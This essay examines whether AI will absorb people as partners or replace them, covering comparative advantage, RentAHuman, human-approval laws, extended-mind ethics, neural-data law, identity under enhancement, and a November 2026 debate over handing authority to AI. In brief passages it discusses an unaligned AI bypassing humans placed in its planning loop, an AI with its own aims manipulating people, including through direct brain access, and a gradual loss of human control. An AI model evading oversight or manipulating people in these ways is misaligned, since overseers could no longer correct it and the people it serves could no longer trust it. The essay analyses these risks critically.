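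Copies of one AI model might reach that point some day, since they can pass on everything they are working with, while people can pass on only summaries. So far they coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, for reasons such as losing context when one agent handed work to another. Newer agents may do better, but OpenAI researchers running thousands of them on open mathematical problems have struggled to get them to divide the work.

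In the model, people lose their jobs gradually if AI replaces them one by one inside mixed firms, and suddenly if AI coordinates well enough for all-AI firms to outcompete firms that employ people. In the second case, the surveyor's employer might go out of business without ever deciding that she was too slow, and she would lose her job anyway. Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts.

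### Eighteen seconds

Economists use the idea of comparative advantage to explain how people could keep their jobs even if AI did everything better. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* illustrates it with a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. He still employs the secretary because typing would take time away from his deals. The secretary is worse at both jobs but has a comparative advantage in typing, because the secretary gives up less valuable work to do it.

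Noahpinion applies the idea to medicine. Suppose an AI produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment and a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and leave the appointment to the doctor. Together they would produce $2,200. If the AI saw the patient, they would produce $1,000 plus the value of whatever the doctor did instead.

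The argument shows that a person's work is worth something to someone with limited AI, but not how much. Suppose an AI can check 100 old map sheets an hour and a surveyor can check half of one. The AI takes 36 seconds per sheet, so an hour of her work saves it 18 seconds. She is worth employing only if the total cost of employing her for that hour is less than the value of 18 seconds of the AI's time.

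| Sheets the AI can check in an hour | AI time saved by an hour of the surveyor's work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 18 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1.8 seconds |

The AI has to spend time briefing her and checking what she sends back. If the briefing takes five seconds and the checking ten, her hour of work saves it three seconds. If it can't rely on her work and redoes the half-sheet to be sure, it saves nothing. The time it spends waiting for her needn't count, since it can do other work, unless the rest of a job has to stop until she finishes.

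If she had no other income, the value of the AI time she saves would have to cover her food and housing. She saves the AI 144 seconds in an eight-hour day, which is worth 40 cents if AI time is worth $10 an hour. At $10,000 an hour it is worth $400, which is a good day's wage. So her pay could rise even as the AI got better, provided that AI time became valuable enough.

Noahpinion expects that a capable AI might keep its human partners. When readers objected that computing power would become too cheap for this to happen, Noahpinion replied that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society will pay more for whatever AI does best. Society could pay more, but only if something keeps AI scarce. If anyone could run another copy for $10 an hour, nobody would pay a surveyor more than five cents for an hour's work that the copy could do in 18 seconds.

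Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for a whole economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages move towards the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the work. For the surveyor's hour, that is the value of those 18 seconds of computing. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, mainly because the computers' output keeps growing.

How well comparative advantage protects people also depends on what limits the supply of AI. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, as Noahpinion acknowledges, but they needed stables on valuable city land and people to look after them. Comparative advantage protects people if the limit on AI is something they don't use, such as computer chips. It protects them much less if the limit is energy or land, because AI's owners could then bid up the price of things people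 need to live. Noahpinion thinks most governments would prevent this and favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much energy or land.

A powerful AI might not trade with people at all. In theory, both sides can do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone, but the stronger side may have other options, such as taking the weaker side's land. People who make this point often add that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies that ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could keep a small cafeteria's floor clean for about $5 a day in food. She argues that people don't hire ants because they can't explain the job to them, whereas an AI could explain jobs to people.

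Easier communication makes the surveyor easier to brief, but it can't make her hour worth more than 18 seconds. Grace acknowledges that ants can get into places people can't, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything people do. She still expects people to have niche uses for a while.

Comparative advantage is also a poor argument for the external brain. If briefing a person and checking her work make her too expensive, the cheapest way to employ her is to give her a whole job and leave her to do it alone. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential to growth, from "supplementary" work, which isn't. In his model, the economy automates all of the bottleneck work and may leave some of the supplementary work to people. He suggests that much of today's work "may never be automated" because the computing power is needed for more important work (quoted in Fortune, 2026). People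 in such an economy would still have jobs, but in supplementary work that wasn't worth using AI for.

### Work that needs a body

The 18-second limit applies only to work that the AI can do. If it can't do a job, a person who produces half a unit an hour is still worth having. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) distinguishes three reasons a task might stay with people: they do it better, the law or an institution requires a person, or the task loses its value if AI does it. A eulogy, for instance, may be worth little to the family if none of the speakers knew the person who died.

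Physical work is the clearest current example of something people do better than AI. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs, choose workers and pay them. Semafor reports that the site soon had more than 11,000 advertisements, including $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington and $100 an hour to play exhibition badminton. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and, unable to fetch more itself, paid someone to bring it.

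The supply of willing people was much larger than the demand. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites a WIRED figure of more than 518,000 sign-ups by the middle of that month, or about 47 people for each advertisement. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Many of the advertisements also sound more like stunts than work an agent needed. The site shows that an agent can hire a person, but it provides little evidence of how many people agents will want to hire.

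The company is more confident. In its profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, it predicts that AI will increase demand for human work and mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. It also supplies workers to collect data for AI and robotics companies. Some of those workers may be helping to build robots that will later do physical jobs, so a partnership that depends on AI's inability to do physical work may not last.

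On RentAHuman, the agent sets the job and uses a person as a resource to carry it out, which is nearly the reverse of what the external-brain thesis promises. The person who delivers the beer may know nothing about the plan she is helping with. When the surveyor's agent asks whether a boundary follows the hedge or the fence, the surveyor is at least working on a job she set herself.

### Approval by law

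The law sometimes assumes that people are involved where they may not be. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person who can hire someone. It recalls the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's warning, some 40 years ago, that a company might one day lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same.

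A legal duty of human approval would make it harder to drop human partners and would ease the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If every boundary plan needs a licensed surveyor's approval, a firm that employs a surveyor no longer loses clients to one that doesn't, because all its competitors need one too. The hour she spends on approval delays every firm equally. The rule works less well where clients can buy from a country without it, and an industry that finds it expensive will lobby against it. It also doesn't suit urgent decisions, such as those of a bank under attack, which can't wait an hour for approval.

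Hernández-Orallo and Vold's warning about doctors who merely sign what a program produces applies here too. Demirer and colleagues' model suggests that a firm that had to keep the surveyor would put her at the end of one long chain of AI steps, where a single check covers everything.

Keeping people in some steps might be worth the delay if it makes an AI system safer. niplav considers having people replace the parts of the system that are most likely to form dangerous plans. People could do the long-term planning while the AI handled the short term. Long-term planning requires relatively few decisions, so human slowness would delay the system least there. But the people could also interfere with the AI, which would give an unaligned AI with any ability to plan a reason to bypass them.

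### What people want

An AI that works for people needs to know what they want, and they are the final authority on that. In one design niplav describes, the AI presents a person with several possible outcomes, she signals how much she likes each, and the AI looks for the most reliable way to bring about the one she rated highest. Even if she were extremely slow, the AI would still need her, because its search depends on her ratings.

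This is a reason to keep the client more than the surveyor. The client wants to build a garage without starting a feud with his neighbour, and he can tell the agent so himself. The surveyor may be good at finding out what clients really mean, but an AI could learn that skill as it learned the others. It could also learn to predict the client's answers and consult him less often. But niplav doubts that the brain contains a clear list of ultimate aims, separate from people's plans and habits, that an AI could read off, so consulting people may remain necessary for some time.

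All of this assumes that the AI, or whoever owns it, cares about satisfying people. An AI with aims of its own would want to know what people want only if that helped it predict or persuade them.

An aligned AI might also keep people involved because they value taking part. If it valued human agency for its own sake, meaning people's ability to make their own decisions and act on them, it would have reason to include the surveyor even if she slowed the work down. The time she spent on the work would be part of what the AI was trying to provide.

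Such an AI might still take over most of her job. It would have to ask which decisions she wanted to keep. She might happily give up checking map sheets but insist on a say in what the council builds at the end of her road. The AI would also have to tell her when her choice was likely to turn out worse than the one it would have made, and then let her choose anyway.

The main obstacle is that the surveyor doesn't own the agent. If it is aligned with her employer, and he wants the report in six minutes, it will leave her out. Developers could build AI that gave weight to the interests of everyone its work affected, but a firm that bought it would be slower than a rival with a more obedient model. An AI's concern for human agency, like the duty of approval, would protect her job only if it also applied to her employer's competitors.

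## What either outcome would mean for people

If an employer replaces the surveyor with an AI agent, she loses her job. If AI has become part of how she thinks and its developer withdraws it, she loses something closer to a skill or a memory. Employment law has rules for the first case, but lawyers and philosophers have only begun to work out what anyone would owe her in the second.

### When breaking a device is an assault

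Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, argue that some attacks on devices could be attacks on people:

1. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for her mental faculties is an assault.
2. A device can be such a part if it is properly integrated into her thinking.
3. So intentionally damaging that device is plausibly an assault.

The first premise draws on a British ruling that bodily injury includes injury to parts of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". The judge was thinking of organs, nerves and the brain, but Carter and Palermos point out that he described the parts by what they do.

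The second premise comes from the extended mind, but Carter and Palermos replace the four conditions drawn from Otto's notebook with a different test. The person and the device must keep affecting each other throughout the task, as in a long calculation on paper. An assistant might pass while the surveyor reworks a letter with it line by line. Her contact list fails because it only supplies a number, although it came out best under the four conditions. A court would therefore have to choose between theories of the mind before it could say whether a man who wiped her contacts had assaulted her.

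Carter and Palermos's best example is Neil Harbisson, an artist born without colour vision. He wears an "eyeborg", a device fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds, and he now has a favourite colour, aubergine. In 2012 police officers at a demonstration thought he was filming them and tried to pull the device off. Carter and Palermos ask us to imagine that the officers had damaged it without touching his body, so that each colour produced the sound of a different one. It would seem wrong to treat this only as damage to property.

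Their other example is less convincing. A hacker's malware ruins two laptops, one new and one its owner has spent two years setting up to suit how he works. On their view, only the second owner has suffered an assault. But the hacker did the same thing to both owners and knew nothing about either, so it is hard to say that he intended to harm one man's mind and only the other man's property.

To the objection that damaging a laptop can't be assault because laptops are replaceable, Carter and Palermos reply that natural legs would be replaceable once bionic ones worked as well, but an attack that cost someone a leg would still be an assault and not just damage to property. They accept that backups weaken the case for protecting hardware, but say this makes it more important to protect the online accounts that hold the backups. They don't recommend changing the law yet, only taking the idea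 seriously.

One patient has already lost a device she had come to think of as part of herself. Rita Leggett, who has epilepsy, had a brain implant that warned her of seizures in time to take medication. The company behind it ran out of money, and she had to have it removed against her wishes. *The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025) describes the harm to her as severe and irreversible. A duty to keep supporting the implant might have helped her, but a law against assault might not have, since nobody attacked her.

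Cassinadri argues that an interference violates a person's mental integrity if she hasn't consented to it and it both bypasses her reasoning and harms her mentally. He would extend this protection to devices that are part of a mind, but give priority to the person's own brain and self if a device manipulates her. This deals sensibly with Gertler's case of Elsa, since it would protect her from the demon even if the demon counted as part of her mind.

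### Searching a phone or a mind

Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (Palermos, 2023) argues that if a phone holds part of someone's memory, reading it may be a way of reading her mind. Until now, people have had nearly absolute privacy of thought without any law to protect it, because others could see almost nothing of the detailed contents of their brains. If minds extend into devices, some of those contents are now stored where others can read them. Palermos calls them mental data and thinks they need much stronger protection than ordinary data. The law might forbid anyone to obtain them under any circumstances, or companies might design devices so that nobody but the user could read them, whatever the law demanded.

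Palermos acknowledges that the police might need such data to prevent a terrorist attack. *Equivocation and Impracticality in Spyridon Palermos' "Data, Metadata, Mental Data?"* (2023) takes this objection further. Most people think the police should be able to search a phone for images of child abuse if they have a warrant, and many might accept a warrant to search a brain for evidence of the same crime if that were possible. If so, calling the data mental doesn't show that its protection should be absolute.

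Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, doubts that searching a phone is comparable to reading a mind. Most people would find mind-reading far worse, and he suggests that this is because thoughts never fit perfectly into words, whereas anything on a phone is already text, pictures or sound. Buller, in *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, gives another reason to be less alarmed, arguing that the mental processes that matter most to a person's integrity are conscious and that only unconscious ones can extend into a device.

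A search of the surveyor's phone could reveal more about her than a brain scan, even if Capriati is right that thoughts and files are different kinds of thing. Brain scanners can recover at best the gist of what someone is thinking, and only if that person cooperates. A stranger with her phone could read several years of her messages and everything she has asked a chatbot.

Strong protection for phones also doesn't depend on the extended mind. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction of a man whose phone the police had searched without a warrant after arresting him. It was enough that a phone holds far more information than anyone used to carry on paper, a reason Justice Samuel Alito also gave. Chief Justice John Roberts did remark that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy", but the ruling didn't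 depend on that comparison.

### The company that owns the device

The police need a warrant to search a person's phone, but the company that runs the owner's AI assistant may need only the owner's agreement to its terms of service. *The ethics of extension* (Stronge, 2026) argues that Clark and Chalmers overlooked such companies. If a phone is part of its owner's mind, the owner pays a monthly fee for part of their mind, and someone else puts advertisements in it.

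The company can also change the assistant. Suppose an update makes it recommend one brand of drone. By Cassinadri's standard, the update might violate the surveyor's mental integrity if she hadn't agreed to it, couldn't notice its influence and was harmed as a result. If the assistant is only a tool, the update looks more like undisclosed advertising, for which consumer law already has remedies. She would have good reason to object either way, but compensation for a bad drone would hardly make up for a violation of her mental integrity.

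Stronge proposes public or cooperative ownership of the technologies people think with, on the model of publicly owned water companies. He also favours free or subsidised access, so that society doesn't divide into people with good cognitive extensions and people without them. But a government that ran everyone's assistant would have even more power over its citizens than a company has over its customers, who can switch to another company. Stronge also suggests assistants that run on their users' own computers, under their control, which seems safer. Neither a company nor a government could easily alter the surveyor's assistant without her knowledge.

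### Brain-data law in late 2026

Several American states have begun to protect brain data, but their laws leave out the devices most people use. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists four states with laws in force or enacted by February 2026: Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut. Most of Connecticut's law took effect on 1 July. All four states define neural data as information generated by measuring nervous system activity, according to *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (Mathews, 2025).

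State laws on neural data vary. Colorado's covers only data that is used, or intended to be used, to identify someone. Connecticut's covers data from the brain and spinal cord but not from nerves in the rest of the body. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* notes that California exempts inferred data and Montana exempts "nonneural information". Some bills that states considered in 2026, including in Illinois and Vermont, would let individuals sue.

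These definitions seem to exclude what people type into a phone or a chatbot, because neither normally measures nervous activity. A headband that turned the surveyor's thoughts into text would probably produce neural data, but if she typed the same words on a phone, they would get only whatever protection the law gives ordinary personal data. Solove (2026) argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that protecting neural data alone is insufficient. This example suggests why, since a company can usually learn more about what someone thinks from her messages than from her brainwaves.

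The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can use its general powers to act against unfair or deceptive uses of brain data. The federal health-privacy law covers brain data from medical settings, but most consumer devices fall outside it. A Senate bill introduced in September 2025, the MIND Act, would have the commission study the problem. It was still in committee in January 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *Emerging U.S. Regulation of Neural Data*.

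Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. The European Union's general data-protection law covers all personal data, including chatbot conversations, but doesn't treat those conversations as part of a person's mind.

White and Skorburg (2023) argue in *Why Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act Needs "Mental Data"* that AI law should go further. They describe a dieting app that records when, where and with whom someone eats. Software can use these records to detect bingeing, fasting and the accompanying states of mind, though regulators might consider the records harmless. White and Skorburg admit that philosophers disagree about when an app is part of a mind. They reply that Britain passed a law recognising crabs and octopuses as sentient even though nobody has settled what sentience is.

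### From 10 per cent to 99

Privacy and ownership matter only if the person survives the integration. In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, Schneider imagines a shop that sells brain enhancements, including a chip that gives its owner extraordinary mathematical ability. She argues that a customer who bought enough enhancements might cease to exist.

One danger is the loss of conscious experience, since nobody knows whether microchips can support it. If they can't, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it with chips would end it, even if the body went on talking as before. niplav's commenter quotes a similar speculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that people might hand over so many skills to unconscious modules that they stopped experiencing anything.

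The other danger would remain even if chips were conscious. Many who hope to merge with AI think that a person is a pattern, like a program that can move to a new computer. Schneider objects that a pattern can exist in two places at once, but a person can't. If a clinic copied the surveyor's pattern into an android while she sat in the waiting room, she would not find herself in the android. Enhancements also change the pattern, and it's unclear from the theory how much it can change before it belongs to someone else. Requiring the pattern to continue along a single path through space and time would rule out the android, but it still wouldn't settle how many chips someone could add and remain the same person.

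The best-known replies come from theories of psychological continuity, which the philosopher Derek Parfit developed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On such a theory, the surveyor survives if enough memories, intentions and character traits connect her from each day to the next. Parfit set the threshold at half the number of connections that nearly everyone keeps from day to day. Because the connections need only form an overlapping chain, a woman of 70 may remember nothing from the age of four and still be the same person as the child.

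Suppose the artificial share of the surveyor's thinking rises from 10 per cent to 99. This could happen in two very different ways. Engineers could leave her brain alone and keep adding to the AI connected to it, or they could operate every month, each time replacing 5 per cent of what remains of her brain.

| Artificial share of her thinking | Size of the AI if her brain is untouched (brain = 1) | Monthly operations if engineers replace her brain |
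|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 45 |
| 99% | 99 | 90 |

In the first case, the AI ends up 99 times the size of her brain, but she hasn't lost any brain cells. Whether a person is a brain or a chain of memories, she still exists when the AI makes up 99 per cent of the combined system. If she disconnects it, she may be out of practice at thinking without it, but she will still be alive. She could still lose control of the combined system, because being 1 per cent of it doesn't guarantee her a say in what it does.

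The theories differ on the second case, which takes seven and a half years. If each new part does exactly what the old one did, psychological continuity implies that she survives all 90 operations. If a person is her living brain, she probably doesn't survive, but no single operation obviously kills her. Parfit used a similar series of cases to argue that the question "Is it still her?" may have no definite answer somewhere in the middle of the series.

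Now suppose that each operation also leaves intact only 95 per cent of the surveyor's remaining original memories and traits. Each step stays well above Parfit's threshold, so the chain never breaks. Yet after 90 steps, the person who is continuous with her has only about 1 per cent of those memories and traits (0.95 to the power of 90). Parfit thought that identity mattered less than these psychological connections, which come in degrees. On his view, the surveyor might reasonably care less about what happens to her distant successor, even if that person is technically her. He would also say that in the case of the android copy, what matters about survival could continue in both.

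These replies show that merging needn't kill anyone, but Schneider's worry remains because a customer in the shop can't find out which theory is true. She recommends humility about the question, which favours adding to a brain over replacing parts of it, since adding is safe under more of the theories. Removing an added device can still do harm, as Leggett's case shows.

### Who controls the merged system

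People have some natural defences against manipulation by speech, because their ancestors lived among others who tried to deceive them. niplav points out that evolution gave the brain no comparable defence against a direct attack on its neurons. The surveyor can reread a bad argument that an AI puts on a screen and disagree with it, but if the AI could make her feel confident directly, she might have no argument to disagree with. Advice to check the source would help little, since the AI could also make her feel that she had checked.

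Access to these devices could be unequal even if nobody were forced to use them. Dean Ball, who now works on strategy at OpenAI, hoped in early 2024 that people would merge with AI, mostly through devices that need no surgery. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, he called merging an intensely personal choice and was sceptical of regulation. But he expected people who merged to outcompete those who didn't, "perhaps comically so", and concluded that governments would eventually have to protect anyone who opted out. A surveyor who objected on religious grounds would be free to refuse a device, but she could lose her business if every other surveyor in the county had one that doubled their output.

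The most serious version of the worry concerns governments. In *A new x-risk factor*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rafferty (2020) argues that brain-computer interfaces could make a permanent worldwide dictatorship more likely. Dictatorships often fall because of insiders, such as officials who hide their doubts until they see a chance to act. A device that could read attitudes would expose these people before they acted. If it could also stimulate the brain, a regime might use it to punish disloyal thoughts as they occurred or to stop people from becoming angry at the government.

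For this to work, nearly everyone would have to wear a device that could read and alter attitudes in detail. Present implants are far from able to do this, and a government would struggle to operate on millions of unwilling people. Rafferty's argument is therefore more a reason to be careful about what companies build over the coming decades than a warning about the implants of 2026.

Surveillance is the nearer danger, and it doesn't require a brain interface. A government can already use AI to read its citizens' messages. It might also stop needing their loyalty if machines took over the work of its soldiers and police.

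### What people hope to gain

The case for integration is strongest for people who have lost an ability or never had it. Leggett lived an almost normal life while she had her implant. Carter and Palermos mention people with dementia who use phones and social media in place of failing memories, much as Otto uses his notebook. Without a device, they would often have to depend on someone else for everything.

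Ball's larger hope is that AI will change thought as writing did. Before writing, nobody could look at a thought and come back to it the next day, so long chains of reasoning were very hard to build. He imagines an AI that shows a person unnoticed connections between her ideas. niplav lists more specific possibilities, such as holding 11 things in mind at once instead of about seven, or sending a colleague a complicated idea without explaining it. If the surveyor could give her trainee her whole sense of how old boundaries run, he might need far fewer years of practice. All of this depends on solving the problem of writing to the brain.

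People also hope that merging will give them a stake in what AI achieves. In one sense it could, because someone who understands a proof her AI helped her find has gained something a spectator hasn't. But merging wouldn't guarantee her a share of the money and power. An economic stake depends on property, wages and taxes, and merging is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Someone could be thoroughly integrated with an AI whose earnings all go to its developer, or own shares in the developer without ever using the AI.

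### When nobody needs your work

The surveyor can ask for a pay rise because her employer would lose reports if she left. If an agent can produce the same reports without her, he loses nothing by refusing. Strikes work for the same reason, since they stop something that somebody needs. People who lose their jobs to AI therefore lose an income and one of their main ways of getting another.

Anything they receive after that depends on someone else's decision. If AI systems control the economy, it depends on those systems' goals. If people control the systems, it depends on which people, and on whether courts and elections can still make them share.

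Being unneeded doesn't always lead to neglect. Many countries support retired people fairly well, though they do no paid work. But retired people vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to retire too. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because their governments can raise money without needing much of their citizens' labour. Many have been corrupt or repressive, while Norway has saved much of its oil money for its citizens. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests people should secure their claim on AI's wealth while they still have bargaining power.

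In the best version of displacement, the surveyor has a good income and no employer. She surveys medieval field boundaries because she enjoys it, sees more of her friends and leaves the running of the economy to AI, which does it better than people did. She is free but not in charge. Other versions look similar from a distance:

| | Are her needs met? | Can she live as she likes? | Can people change the arrangement? |
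|---|---|---|---|
| Free citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes, by voting |
| Well-kept pet | Yes | Within limits set for her | No |
| Conditional allowance | While she behaves | No | No |
| Neglect | No | Only in theory | No |

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Musk recently repeated his claim that people will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. A Labrador can have an excellent life, and if the AI were kind enough, the outcome in the second row might be as pleasant as the one in the first. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, would still object to the second outcome. On their view, a slave whose master never interferes is not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

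People need to keep the ability to change their arrangement with AI, but they could do so while handing over almost all day-to-day decisions. Individuals arguably control very little now. A citizen has one vote among millions and can't set interest rates, but she and her fellow citizens can together remove the people who do. Without a similar power over AI, people would be more like pets, which can't remove their owners.

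People might lose control without noticing. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears nobody will understand finance, politics or science within 5 to 20 years. Citizens who can't tell how the system works may still have a vote but no idea what to vote for. If they asked an AI to explain, they would be relying on the system to report on itself.

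### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, believed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once an AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than anyone else, refusing to let it decide is irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive less if the cars are safer than human drivers.

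Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he described a possible future economy in which AI systems decide what makes sense to reward in people and distribute resources accordingly, perhaps on principles derived from human values. But he also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

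Rival executives had been taking the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He opposes letting AI govern society but thinks it is often desirable to let it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he also accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they repeat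 slogans about human control without making their products any different. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

The earlier remarks are mostly compatible with the denial, since an AI that drives a car isn't governing anybody. The economy in which AI distributes resources, which Amodei offered as one possibility, is harder to reconcile with it, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Many real decisions also fit both sides of his distinction between tasks and governing. If a council has an AI approve building plans, each approval is a task, but after 10,000 approvals the AI has in effect decided what the town looks like.

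Amodei also has a point about his rivals. All these companies sell agents that do more and more work without asking anyone, whatever their chief executives say about human agency.

### Integration for some, or for a while

Both outcomes could happen. A patient may depend on an implant for the rest of her life while an agent takes over her old job. The law might require people to keep working closely with AI in some professions, while AI replaces them in others. Integration could also be temporary, as human-computer teams were in chess.

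Even a short period of real partnership with AI could be valuable. If it lasted 15 years, people could use that time to write laws, acquire a share of the wealth and decide which powers never to give up, and they would be negotiating while they were still needed. The partnership could also make them complacent, since everything would seem to be going well.

Enhancement might help during that time even if it never let people keep up. Yudkowsky and Soares compare trying to keep pace with AI to building a cyborg horse, but they still write in their supplement to If Anyone Builds It that "humanity should be augmenting humans". They think smarter people might find a way out of the danger from superhuman AI. People don't have to think as fast as an AI to work out how to make one safe before anyone builds it.

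That hope depends on timing. Smarter people could also build dangerous AI sooner, and an enhancement that takes 20 years to develop would not help with a problem that arrives in five. Yudkowsky and Soares say that augmentation is no substitute for halting AI research. A halt or a long slowdown would give enhanced researchers time to do the work. Without one, the people deciding how much to hand over to AI will probably have much the same brains as people have now.
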